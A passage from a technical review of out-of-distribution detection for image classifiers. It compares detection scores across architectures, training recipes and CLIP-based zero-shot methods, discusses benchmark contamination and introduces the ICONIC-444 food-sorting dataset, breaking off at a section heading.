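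The oracle is also weaker evidence than Li and colleagues claim. It is a linear classifier, while the Mahalanobis and KNN scores are not linear functions of the features, so its error is not a strict lower limit on theirs. Any ImageNet-OOD images that show a training class would also add to its error. The oracle's error is about 5% on the largest network, which means that the network's features contain most of the information needed, and the larger obstacle is finding that information without examples of the outliers.

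Two of Li and colleagues' examples depend on questionable outliers. Many of the striped images in Textures show a zebra, so a classifier that confidently labels them as zebras is often right. In a text experiment, they trained a network to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and more than 95% of the pairs in a second collection, SNLI, passed as ID. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so it is a covariate shift, and the detector should accept it in a full-spectrum test.

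The objection to logit-based scores is much weaker when the goal is failure detection. Uncertainty about the label is then close to what a score should measure, which would explain why MSP does so well in those tests. But a score based on uncertainty still cannot catch confident mistakes, such as classifying an airplane as a cat with high confidence.

Li and colleagues propose that detectors should at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio

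$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)} ,$$

and the numerator describes the outliers. Their objection to the "unknown" class, that nobody can list in advance what a system such as a self-driving car will meet, applies here as well. Any detector of new classes has to assume something about the outliers, whether through training images, a choice of features or the tuning of its settings.

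## The same detectors on other architectures and training recipes

Detectors make assumptions about the classifier as well as about the outliers. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and ReAct assumes that outliers cause unusually large activations. Either assumption can hold on one network and fail on another trained on the same classes. OpenOOD's main ImageNet-1K results come from a single ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy. Many public classifiers now reach 80% to 87% with other architectures, extra training data and newer recipes. Detectors rank quite differently on these classifiers.

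### Eleven scores on 26 classifiers

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detection scores on 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers, with NINCO as the outlier set. Twelve of the classifiers were trained only on ImageNet-1K, and nine were first trained on ImageNet-21K. Four began as CLIP models, and one EfficientNet (a convolutional network) was also trained on a set of 300 million images.

KL matching compares an image's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class. The cosine score resembles the maximum cosine of the ImageNet-OOD tests. Relative cosine applies a softmax to the cosines, so an image scores high only if it is much closer to one class than to the others.

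The table summarises the published FPR95 values (in %), averaged over NINCO's 64 classes. The last column gives the number of classifiers on which each score beats MSP.

| Score | Mean over 26 classifiers | Best classifier | Worst classifier | Beats MSP on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 54.7 | 31.2 | 74.0 | 22 |
| Relative cosine | 55.9 | 39.1 | 84.1 | 23 |
| Cosine | 57.0 | 39.3 | 73.0 | 23 |
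| ViM | 59.2 | 32.6 | 89.2 | 17 |
| Maximum logit | 60.2 | 37.8 | 81.2 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis | 61.2 | 27.5 | 87.4 | 15 |
| KL matching | 62.3 | 49.6 | 72.3 | 16 |
| MSP | 62.9 | 47.2 | 78.8 | – |
| ReAct | 64.7 | 37.4 | 97.4 | 14 |
| Energy | 64.7 | 36.9 | 89.1 | 11 |
| KNN | 65.8 | 45.0 | 86.9 | 10 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance and the two cosine scores improve on MSP fairly consistently. The performance of the other scores depends heavily on the classifier. Plain Mahalanobis has the best single result, on a pretrained vision transformer, but it does worse than MSP on 11 classifiers. On the EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images, plain Mahalanobis accepts 87.4% of the outliers, compared with 63.2% for MSP.

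These results explain why the Mahalanobis detector has both a good and a bad reputation. With the right transformer, it outperforms every other score by a wide margin. But it ranks near the bottom on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, and it also does poorly on the ResNet-50 in the NINCO comparison, where its FPR95 is 85.9% against 72.4% for MSP.

The best score varies across the 26 classifiers, but it is never MSP. Relative cosine is best on ten, relative Mahalanobis on six, and five other scores split the remaining ten. Always using relative Mahalanobis would improve on MSP by about eight points on average.

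### Pretraining data

Pretraining on a larger dataset explains much of the difference between classifiers. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reported that fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer improves near-OOD detection even with simple scores such as MSP and Mahalanobis. *ViM* (2022) found that the ViM and Mahalanobis scores were the two best on ImageNet-1K for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

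Five networks in the NINCO comparison come both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table gives their FPR95 (in %) without pretraining and then with it.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 69.5 → 51.9 | 68.1 → 36.9 | 60.0 → 27.5 | 57.1 → 31.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 69.9 → 51.1 | 72.2 → 40.0 | 63.9 → 62.8 | 60.0 → 53.8 |
| DeiT3-B | 67.3 → 61.8 | 87.6 → 56.3 | 64.0 → 53.9 | 59.4 → 48.8 |
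| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7 → 47.2 | 89.1 → 43.3 | 65.8 → 49.6 | 60.6 → 42.4 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 65.3 → 50.7 | 74.5 → 54.1 | 62.5 → 62.9 | 54.9 → 51.6 |

ViT, Swin and DeiT are transformers, and ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 are convolutional networks. Pretraining helps MSP on all five. It helps Mahalanobis by more than 32 points on the ViT but hardly at all on SwinV2 and EfficientNetV2. The energy score is worse than MSP on four of the five networks without pretraining and better on four of the five with it. A researcher who tested only one version of ConvNeXt-B could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the energy score, depending on whether that version was pretrained.

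The ViT's advantage seems to come from its features, not its confidence. With MSP, the pretrained ViT has an FPR95 of 51.9%, worse than the pretrained ConvNeXt's 47.2%.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K could also help because some of its roughly 21,800 classes may later serve as outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each NINCO class for overlap with ImageNet-21K and found no substantial difference in the benefit of pretraining between overlapping and non-overlapping classes. Prior exposure to the outlier classes is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, although the comparison is noisy because some networks without pretraining scored quite differently on the two groups.

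### Black, white and grey images

NINCO also includes 17 synthetic "unit tests" of 400 images each. The images are plain colours, noise and other simple patterns that any good detector should flag. A camera that fails or has a covered lens can produce similar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images, and they report the number of failed tests separately because an average would hide them.

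The table gives the share of images accepted (in %) on four of the tests. The monochrome test uses single-colour images.

| Classifier | Score | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
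| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mahalanobis and ViM accept every black image as in-distribution on both ConvNeXts. They catch almost all the monochrome images on the pretrained one, so a detector can do well on monochrome images and still miss black ones.

ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each fail several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis has the lowest mean FPR95 on NINCO but is unreliable on some of the easiest inputs. The cosine and relative cosine scores each fail several tests on only seven classifiers. MSP makes no mistakes on plain colours, but on the ConvNeXt without pretraining it accepts 60.5% of the images in another test.

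### Weight decay and learning rate

Two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can behave very differently on the unit tests. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) evaluated 296 vision transformers. Of these, 222 came from a public collection that varies the pretraining data, image augmentation, regularisation and fine-tuning learning rate. The other 74 were CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K in different ways.

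The paper lists 54 transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, made by fine-tuning 27 networks at two learning rates each. The table groups them by fine-tuning learning rate and by weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, and gives the range of FPR95 (in %) for the Mahalanobis score.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Networks | NINCO | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
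| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 28.5–41.9 | 0.0–1.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 29.6–51.1 | 0.0–57.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 30.9–47.2 | 27.5–83.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 31.6–52.3 | 32.1–77.7 |

Only larger weight decay combined with a smaller learning rate was reliable on the unit tests. NINCO results barely predict the failures because their ranges overlap almost completely. Accuracy does not predict them either. One pretrained network reached 84.5% accuracy after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate and accepted none of the unit-test images. At the higher rate, it reached 83.9% accuracy but accepted 48.1% of the images and failed 14 of the 17 tests.

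The maximum logit accepted at most 2.3% of the unit-test images on any of the 54 networks, but its FPR95 on NINCO was at least 43.3%. The best detector therefore depends on whether a user is more concerned about objects from unknown classes, such as fur seals, or about images from a broken camera, unless the classifier was trained with the right recipe.

Müller and Hein suggest that larger weight decay gives the features a useful structure and that a small learning rate preserves it. Their results fit the second claim poorly. Before fine-tuning, the 14 networks with larger weight decay accepted between 46.3% and 92.5% of the unit-test images. Fine-tuning at the lower rate therefore created the ability to reject these images rather than preserving it.

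On models pretrained with CLIP, the Mahalanobis score did not improve on logit-based scores, and its FPR95 was commonly above 90%. In the NINCO comparison, however, Mahalanobis beat MSP by about nine points on both CLIP models fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1K (52.7% against 61.9%, and 55.7% against 64.9%). The two groups of models had different fine-tuning recipes, so knowing that a classifier was pretrained with CLIP is not enough to predict which score will work.

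### Feature norms

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace the uneven results of the Mahalanobis score to the norm of the feature vectors. They report that the score's FPR95 on NINCO is 58.2% with a SwinV2-B that has 87.1% accuracy and 31.3% with a ViT-B that has 84.5% accuracy.

If the features really followed the score's Gaussian model, with class means $\mu_c$ and a common covariance $\Sigma$, their squared norm would average

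$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

for images of class $c$. With about a thousand features, individual images would stay close to that average. Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their norms with those of real training images. On the SwinV2, the real norms varied far more, both between classes and within them. On the ViT, they behaved roughly as expected.

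They also measured how far each class's spread deviates from the common covariance. The score is 0 if every class has the same spread, and it was 0.26 for the SwinV2, 0.24 for a DeiT3 and 0.05 for the ViT.

Sharing one covariance across classes hurts detection when their spreads differ. Suppose two equally large classes have variances of 1 and 9 along some direction, so that the shared variance is 5. An outlier 5 units from the mean of the tighter class is five standard deviations away for that class. The detector instead measures $5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, so the outlier looks ordinary.

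The same problem lets black images through. An image with little variation causes weak activations, so its feature vector $h$ is close to zero. Its squared distance to class $c$ is then approximately

$$(0-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (0-\mu_c) = \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c ,$$

which is small for a class whose mean is close to the origin. Classes with large norms inflate $\Sigma$ and make the distance smaller still. The network need not see anything in the image for the detector to accept it.

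Müller and Hein tested the role of the norm by rescaling the outliers' feature vectors without changing their direction. Lengthening the vectors made the outliers easier to detect, and shortening them made the outliers harder to detect.

Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its norm before fitting the means and the covariance:

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert_2} .$$

Normalising the features lowered the deviation score from 0.26 to 0.12 on the SwinV2 and from 0.24 to 0.15 on the DeiT3, but left the ViT at 0.05. The reported improvements are consistent across 44 ImageNet models, with an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO for a large ConvNeXtV2. The ViT result suggests that normalising helps least where the features already fit the model.

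Cosine scores also ignore the norm, which may be why they pass more unit tests. But ignoring the norm is not enough to make a good detector. KNN rescales its features in the same way and still has the highest mean FPR95 in the NINCO comparison.

### Activation shaping on transformers

ReAct and ASH act on the size of individual activations, so they depend on the network differently. Zhang and colleagues compared OpenOOD's ResNet-50 with a ViT-B and a Swin-T, all trained on ImageNet-1K. ASH and ReAct were the two best post-hoc detectors on the ResNet-50 but did much worse on the transformers, which suited relative Mahalanobis much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers have designed most post-hoc detectors around convolutional networks.

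The comparison has one network per architecture, each with its own training recipe. The NINCO results suggest that the recipe may be enough to make ReAct fail. NINCO's ResNet-50 is 80.4% accurate, four points above OpenOOD's, and on this network ReAct accepts 97.4% of the outliers. ReAct's AUROC is 64.6%, against 81.5% for MSP. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, ReAct's near-OOD AUROC is 1.4 points higher than MSP's. The two studies use different outlier sets and may cap activations differently, so the recipe is a likely cause, but these results don't isolate its effect.

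### Data augmentation

Some changes to the training recipe improve detection. Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained with six augmentation methods, none of which was designed for OOD detection. Five alter the training images without changing their labels, and one blends pairs of images. The table gives near-OOD AUROC (in %) on ImageNet-1K.

| Training | Accuracy | MSP | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
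| Standard | 76.18 | 76.02 | 77.38 | 78.17 |
| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 75.78 | 76.70 | 78.21 |
| RandAugment | 76.90 | 76.60 | 78.30 | 79.81 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 77.49 | 79.94 | 82.16 |
| DeepAugment | 76.77 | 76.67 | 78.43 | 79.14 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86 | 79.12 | 78.92 |
| RegMixup | 76.68 | 77.04 | 77.68 | 78.45 |

AugMix raises MSP by 1.5 points and ASH by four, which gives ASH the best near-OOD result in the paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on varied images discourages a network from relying on incidental patterns that outliers may share, such as fine texture.

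The gain is less certain than the table suggests because each row is a single network. On ImageNet-200, where three networks were trained per method, AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC by only half a point, and the other five methods lowered it. RegMixup, which trains on blended images as well as ordinary ones, lowered ASH by three points (82.4% to 79.4%) but raised MSP by 0.8. On the far-OOD sets of ImageNet-1K, five of the six methods also lowered ASH, with PixMix reducing it from 95.7% to 92.2%. Only AugMix improved ASH in all four of these comparisons.

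### Label smoothing, mixup and 56 recipes for one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* separates the effect of the training recipe from that of the architecture more cleanly, by running 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. The recipes include image augmentation, adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network), contrastive pretraining and several modern schedules that combine many techniques. The eight outlier sets are OpenOOD's five, two sets of small greyscale images (digits and clothes) and NINCO's unit tests.

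Three techniques common in modern recipes limit how confident a network becomes. Label smoothing replaces the training target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly smaller number and spreads the rest over the other classes. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by

$$\ln\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1 .$$

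Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so easy photographs can reach much larger gaps than hard ones. Smoothing pulls the gaps for both towards the same value.

Mixup blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. If a mixed image is 70% dog and 30% cat, the ideal gap between those two logits is only $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. In the 56 networks, strong regularisation of this kind compressed the features, made more of them zero or nearly zero, and narrowed the range of the maximum logit. ID images and outliers then overlapped more. Detection worsened most for scores based on logits or large activations, and less for scores based on distances or summary statistics.

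This explanation would also fit the energy score's poor results on NINCO. The score did worse than MSP on eleven of the twelve classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K alone, by as much as 24 points. But those classifiers also differ in architecture, so the results cannot confirm the explanation.

In an analysis of variance, the category of outliers accounts for 34% of the variation in AUROC and the particular pairing of recipe and detector for 21%, far more than the recipe or the detector alone. Without the near-OOD sets, on which every detector struggles, the pairing accounts for 33%. A ranking from one network therefore reflects both the quality of each detector and how well it suits that network.

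SCALE, a variant of ASH, has the best mean rank over the 56 networks (5.2 of 21), and the Gram matrix detector comes second, though their uncertainty ranges overlap. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all reach their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50 recipe, which suggests that their designs fit that recipe too closely. The Gram matrix detector loses only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changes.

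The implementation may explain part of the gap between this second place and the detector's low rank in OpenOOD. *One Model, Many Behaviors* uses a version that follows the original method and draws on layers throughout the network. Including the digits, clothes and synthetic images in the average may also favour the detector, because it reduces the weight of SSB-hard and NINCO.

The paper recommends KNN, Gram matrices or relative Mahalanobis for heavily regularised classifiers. The evidence for KNN is mixed, since it was relatively stable across recipes for a ResNet-50 but lost to MSP on 15 of the 26 classifiers in the NINCO comparison and tied with it on one more.

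### Whether better classifiers are better detectors

In 2022, Vaze and colleagues reported a significant correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to reject unknown ones. Galil and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 across many pretrained networks with MSP as the score. If the relation held generally, improving the classifier would improve detection without further work on the detector.

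For MSP, part of the relation is arithmetic. Averaged over the 56 ResNet-50 networks, MSP separates correctly classified ID images from outliers with an AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified ones with only 67.7%. Overall AUROC weights these two figures by accuracy, so if they stayed the same, each additional point of accuracy would add

$$0.01 \times (90.7 - 67.7) \approx 0.23$$

points of AUROC, simply because there would be fewer misclassified images. For KNN, the two figures are 89.1% and 84.0%, so a point of accuracy adds only 0.05. For the Gram matrix detector, they are 89.7% and 89.7%, and accuracy adds nothing.

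Results for MSP and similar scores are consistent with this. On NINCO, the mean FPR95 of MSP falls roughly linearly as accuracy rises. Müller and Hein (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and the maximum logit's NINCO performance among transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K.

The relation weakens when each classifier is paired with its best detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K then perform about equally well. Their table still shows a trend, with the three most accurate of the twelve averaging 55.0% and the three least accurate 62.5%. These figures use the best of eleven scores on the test outliers, so they show the best achievable results rather than what a user would get.

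Accuracy is a poor predictor of OOD detection performance across models with different types of pretraining. BiT-m, a residual network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, has 82.3% accuracy and an FPR95 of 40.7% with ViM. The EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images has 86.8% accuracy, but its lowest FPR95 is 55.7%. Zhang and colleagues expected their transformers, with over 81% accuracy, to detect OOD inputs better than the ResNet-50, with 76.2%, but found no clear advantage.

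Within a single architecture, *One Model, Many Behaviors* finds that detection improves with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 and then declines slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection is 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. The second correlation is statistically significant because the study has so many measurements, but it is close to zero.

The rise comes mostly from adversarially trained networks. As that training became more aggressive, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and the mean AUROC over all detectors fell from 88.9% to 74.5%. Adversarial training also changes the features, so these networks do not represent inaccurate classifiers in general. The pattern also varies by detector. AUROC rises steeply with accuracy below the baseline for MSP, drops sharply above it for SCALE and ReAct, and does not drop at all for KL matching.

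## Zero-shot detectors built on CLIP and pretrained backbones

The classifiers in the previous section all trained on labelled images of the ID classes. A zero-shot detector needs only the names of those classes. It relies on a vision-language model such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned pictures, so that an image and a fitting caption produce similar vectors. To build a classifier, a researcher puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog" and encodes the sentence. If $g$ is the vector of an image and $t_c$ the vector of class $c$, both scaled to length one, their similarity is the cosine

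$$\ell_c = g \cdot t_c ,$$

and the predicted class is the one with the highest similarity. An image of something unknown should match all the names poorly.

### From similarities to scores

The maximum logit score is simply the highest similarity. MCM (maximum concept matching), from 2022, first turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}} .$$

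Maximum concept matching (MCM) is maximum softmax probability (MSP) with class names in place of a trained last layer. In practice, the two differ only in temperature. CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by about 100 when it classifies, and MSP on CLIP keeps that scale. MCM usually sets $T = 1$, which makes the probabilities almost equal but preserves more information about how the similarities are spread. GL-MCM adds a similar score for image patches, so a small object can also produce a match.

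NegLabel compares the image with about 10,000 further words from WordNet, chosen because they are unlike the class names. In its basic form, the score is the share of the total probability that falls on the class names. With $\ell_n$ for the similarity to unrelated word $n$,

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{\ell_c/T}}{\sum_c e^{\ell_c/T} + \sum_n e^{\ell_n/T}} .$$

Given a photograph of a waterfall, a detector for pet breeds should assign most of the probability to words such as "river", so the score will be low. The method needs no outlier images, but it depends on the word list covering whatever the detector is shown.

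### Seventeen ID datasets

Researchers have developed and compared zero-shot detectors mostly on ImageNet-1K. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, from July 2026, keeps the detectors fixed and changes the ID dataset. Its main table covers seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, all with one CLIP model. Six of the detectors need no ID images, and the seventh, Mahalanobis, needs a set of unlabelled ID images, which CLIP labels itself.

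The study's native evaluations pair each of ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST with its own OpenOOD outlier sets. Its reference-shift evaluations always use OpenOOD's ImageNet outliers, while the ID set changes to birds, food, satellite pictures, drawings and so on. The table gives FPR95 in % for some of the ID sets. The last two rows cover 16 datasets, leaving out the textures dataset because its outliers included images taken from it.

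| ID set | NegLabel | Mahalanobis | GL-MCM | MCM | Energy | Max. logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 47 | 96 | 51 | 61 | 97 | 75 | 68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 70 | 15 | 24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89 | 39 | 68 | 83 | 78 | 65 | 87 |
| MNIST | 70 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 33 | 24 | 35 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2 | 2 | 47 | 23 | 21 | 2 | 77 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 38 | 0 | 88 | 98 | 22 | 61 | 98 |
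| Infograph (diagrams) | 49 | 81 | 86 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Mean | 36.5 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 68.1 | 51.3 | 63.7 |
| Worst | 89 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Of the seven detectors, NegLabel ranks first on ImageNet-1K and last on CIFAR-100, while the Mahalanobis detector ranks sixth on ImageNet-1K and first on CIFAR-100. The rank correlation between the two datasets is −0.57, so detectors that rank higher on ImageNet-1K tend to rank lower on CIFAR-100. Seven detectors are a small sample for a correlation, but the gaps between them are tens of points wide. Each detector accepts more than 80% of the outliers for at least one ID set.

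The reference-shift tests are weaker evidence of how well detectors recognize new classes. EuroSAT contains satellite images, while its outliers are mostly everyday photographs, so a detector can separate the two by style alone. This may fully explain the Mahalanobis detector's perfect score. The reversal between ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100 does not depend on these comparisons, because it occurs within the native tests.

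A second experiment used all the test images and three vision-language models, CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, to compare the five detectors that need only class names. The researchers averaged six styles of the DomainNet dataset into one entry, leaving 13 ID sets. The best detector changed with the model on seven of them. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, MSP was best with CLIP (32.6%), while the maximum logit was best with SigLIP2 (10.9%) and PE-Core (12.4%). MCM's FPR95 on MNIST was 31.5% with CLIP and 88.9% with SigLIP2. Few of these reversals were close. In 33 of the 39 combinations of model and ID set, the best detector won in more than 95% of resamplings.

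The averages are more consistent than the individual results. The maximum logit has the lowest mean FPR95 of the five detectors on all three models, at 41.3%, 31.1% and 27.1%. This supports using the maximum logit as a default, but eight of the 13 ID sets come from the reference-shift tests. On the native tests with CLIP, with each dataset family weighted equally, GL-MCM has the lowest mean, at 38.1% against 40.2% for the maximum logit. On ImageNet-1K alone, GL-MCM's lead is about 20 points.

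### Level, sharpness and the word list

The paper's explanation, summarized in its title, distinguishes level from sharpness. Level is the similarity to the best-matching class name, $\max_c \ell_c$. Sharpness is how far that similarity exceeds the average over all names, $\max_c \ell_c - \bar\ell$. Suppose a detector knows three bird species. A bird photograph has similarities of 0.33, 0.30 and 0.29 to their names, and a photograph of a bridge has 0.20, 0.17 and 0.16. The bird has a much higher level, but both images have the same sharpness because the gaps are identical. At $T = 1$, MCM gives both a score of 0.341, so it cannot separate them.

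MCM shares this weakness with MSP, because both use a softmax. Cosines also differ by only a few tenths, so at $T = 1$ the exponentials are nearly linear. With $K$ classes,

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\left(\max_c \ell_c - \bar\ell\right) ,$$

which depends on the image only through its sharpness. Replacing MCM with the plain difference changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points in the study's main tests.

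On CUB-200, a photograph of a bird resembles all 200 bird names to some degree, so its similarity scores are high but the best match stands out only modestly. The maximum logit, which measures how high the best score is, accepts 2% of the outliers, while MCM, which measures how much that score stands out, accepts 23%. MCM works better on ImageNet-1K, where one of the 1,000 varied names usually fits an ID image much better than the rest. Part of this advantage comes from the number of names, because an outlier is more likely to resemble one by chance when there are more of them. On random subsets of ImageNet's classes, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the subsets grew.

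CLIP's text vectors mostly describe ordinary photographs, so satellite images do not clearly match any class name. MCM's AUROC on EuroSAT is 20.2%, which means it usually scores outliers as more likely to be in-distribution (ID) than the ID images.

The paper treats the energy score as another measure of level. At $T = 1$, energy is approximately

$$\log K + \bar\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\ell) ,$$

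and therefore follows the average similarity to all the names, not the best one. The two quantities can lead to very different results. The energy score has an FPR95 of 22% on EuroSAT, against 61% for the maximum logit, but 97% on ImageNet-1K, against 75%. An average over 1,000 unrelated names contains little information about whether one of them fits, so "level" covers two rather different signals.

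The third part of the explanation is the corpus from which NegLabel draws its words. It chooses them again for each ID set, but 89.5% to 93.0% of the words it chose for other ID sets were the same as for ImageNet. Relative to MCM, these nearly identical lists lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on MNIST. A later method, CSP, uses phrases built from WordNet nouns and adjectives. It does better than NegLabel on all three, with an FPR95 of 41.5% on ImageNet-1K, but it still accepts 81.1% of the outliers on CIFAR-100.

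To test the explanation, the researchers gave each detector the information it lacked. They converted three numbers (the original score, a level score and a sharpness score) into percentiles among 1,000 unlabelled ID images. The new score is the lowest percentile, so an image scores low if any of the three is unusual. On the native tests, this reduced MCM's mean FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Adding only level reduced it to 32.0%, and adding only sharpness reduced it to 37.5%. Adding random noise instead raised it to 54.1%, so the gain comes from the added information and not simply from a stricter rule.

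It is less clear how far the new method transfers. The researchers developed it on smaller versions of the same five native tests, then applied it with fixed settings to SigLIP2 and PE-Core. MCM improved by an average of 14.3 points with SigLIP2 and 8.6 points with PE-Core, but it got worse on five of the ten tests.

### CLIP and DINOv2 on the ImageNet outliers

Zhang and colleagues had already included CLIP and DINOv2 in OpenOOD v1.5. Zero-shot CLIP improved far-OOD detection, but its effect on near-OOD detection was unclear. The 2026 results for each outlier set show a similar divide between near- and far-OOD detection. The table gives MCM's FPR95 (%) with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset.

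| Outlier set | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 88.7 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| NINCO (near) | 79.9 | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| Textures (far) | 59.5 | 54.1 | 42.7 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 43.7 | 30.8 | 28.5 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 31.9 | 30.5 | 28.0 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues also found zero-shot CLIP weak on NINCO, their dataset. CLIP's 79.9% is no better than MSP's result on the worst of their 26 trained classifiers, although the two figures are averaged differently over NINCO's classes. Newer vision-language models have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

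DINOv2's developers trained it on images without captions or labels, so it cannot work from class names. A researcher must add a classification layer and train it on ID images. In OpenOOD's tests, DINOv2 consistently outperformed a vision transformer trained with labels. It had also trained on far more images, so the result cannot separate the benefit of label-free training from that of more data.

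### Outliers that the backbone has already seen

The outliers in a benchmark are supposed to show classes the model was not trained on, but a backbone may have been pretrained on those classes even if its last layer was trained without them. ImageNet-OOD and the 980 classes of SSB-hard come entirely from ImageNet-21K, on which many public backbones were trained. SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet, so half of that average comes from classes that such a backbone was trained to recognize. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the overlap for CLIP, because the company has not released the training images.

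NegLabel has a related problem. Its words and ImageNet-21K's classes both come from WordNet, so its list of unrelated words can contain the name of a test outlier. NegLabel keeps only words unlike the in-distribution class names, which probably excludes the names of near outliers but not distant ones. Some of its advantage on ImageNet may come from this shared source.

When a backbone has learned the outlier classes during pretraining, a benchmark score measures how well the detector separates two groups of known classes. The score is a reasonable estimate of performance for a system whose real outliers will be common objects, but it is probably too optimistic for a system that will encounter objects absent from the pretraining data.

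The evidence that prior exposure inflates scores is mixed. The NINCO overlap test described in the previous section found no substantial difference between outlier classes that are in ImageNet-21K and those that are not. NINCO suits this test because 35 of its 64 classes come from Species, a dataset designed to exclude ImageNet-21K classes. NINCO's fur seals showed that pretraining on a class does not guarantee its detection.

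### ICONIC-444

One way to avoid the overlap is to photograph things that pretraining sets do not contain. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) did this for *ICONIC-444* with a food-sorting machine. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, including 387 foods, such as wheat varieties, nuts and pasta, and 57 other materials, such as glass and stones.

The researchers object to existing datasets on several grounds. CIFAR images are small, and many ImageNet outlier sets contain training classes. NINCO is clean but small, and ImageNet-OOD is larger but familiar to pretrained networks. Neither lets a researcher control how similar the known and unknown classes are. Datasets of bird species or aircraft models allow fine distinctions but are so small that most researchers start from an ImageNet-pretrained network.

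The team poured one kind of object at a time onto a vibrating conveyor that fed a chute, and cleaned the machine between classes. A camera photographed each object once, in free fall against a blue backlight, at 56 micrometres per pixel. The team then used software and manual checks to remove images of dust, fragments and touching objects. Reviewers inspected 63,936 of the final images and found unexpected objects in 25, or 0.04%. They could not tell wheat varieties apart by eye, so those labels depend on the suppliers.

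A classifier might have exploited differences in lighting between recording sessions. To check this, the researchers replaced the almonds in one group of seven classes with plain blue and trained a network on the remaining background. Its accuracy was 18.8%, compared with 95.6% when the almonds were visible, so the background contained almost no information about the class.

The benchmark has four ID tasks, with 7 almond classes, 12 wheat varieties, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 undamaged foods. The near-OOD images show other food classes and the far-OOD images show non-food items, all taken with the same camera. "Extreme" outliers are photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, and a fourth group contains synthetic images. In the largest task, the near outliers include deliberately damaged foods, such as pasta with drilled holes. A sorting machine should reject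 them, but under the strict definition a damaged piece of pasta still belongs to a known class. The dataset is therefore free of contamination according to its labels, but part of its near-OOD test measures sensitivity to changes in known objects.

### How detectors rank on ICONIC-444

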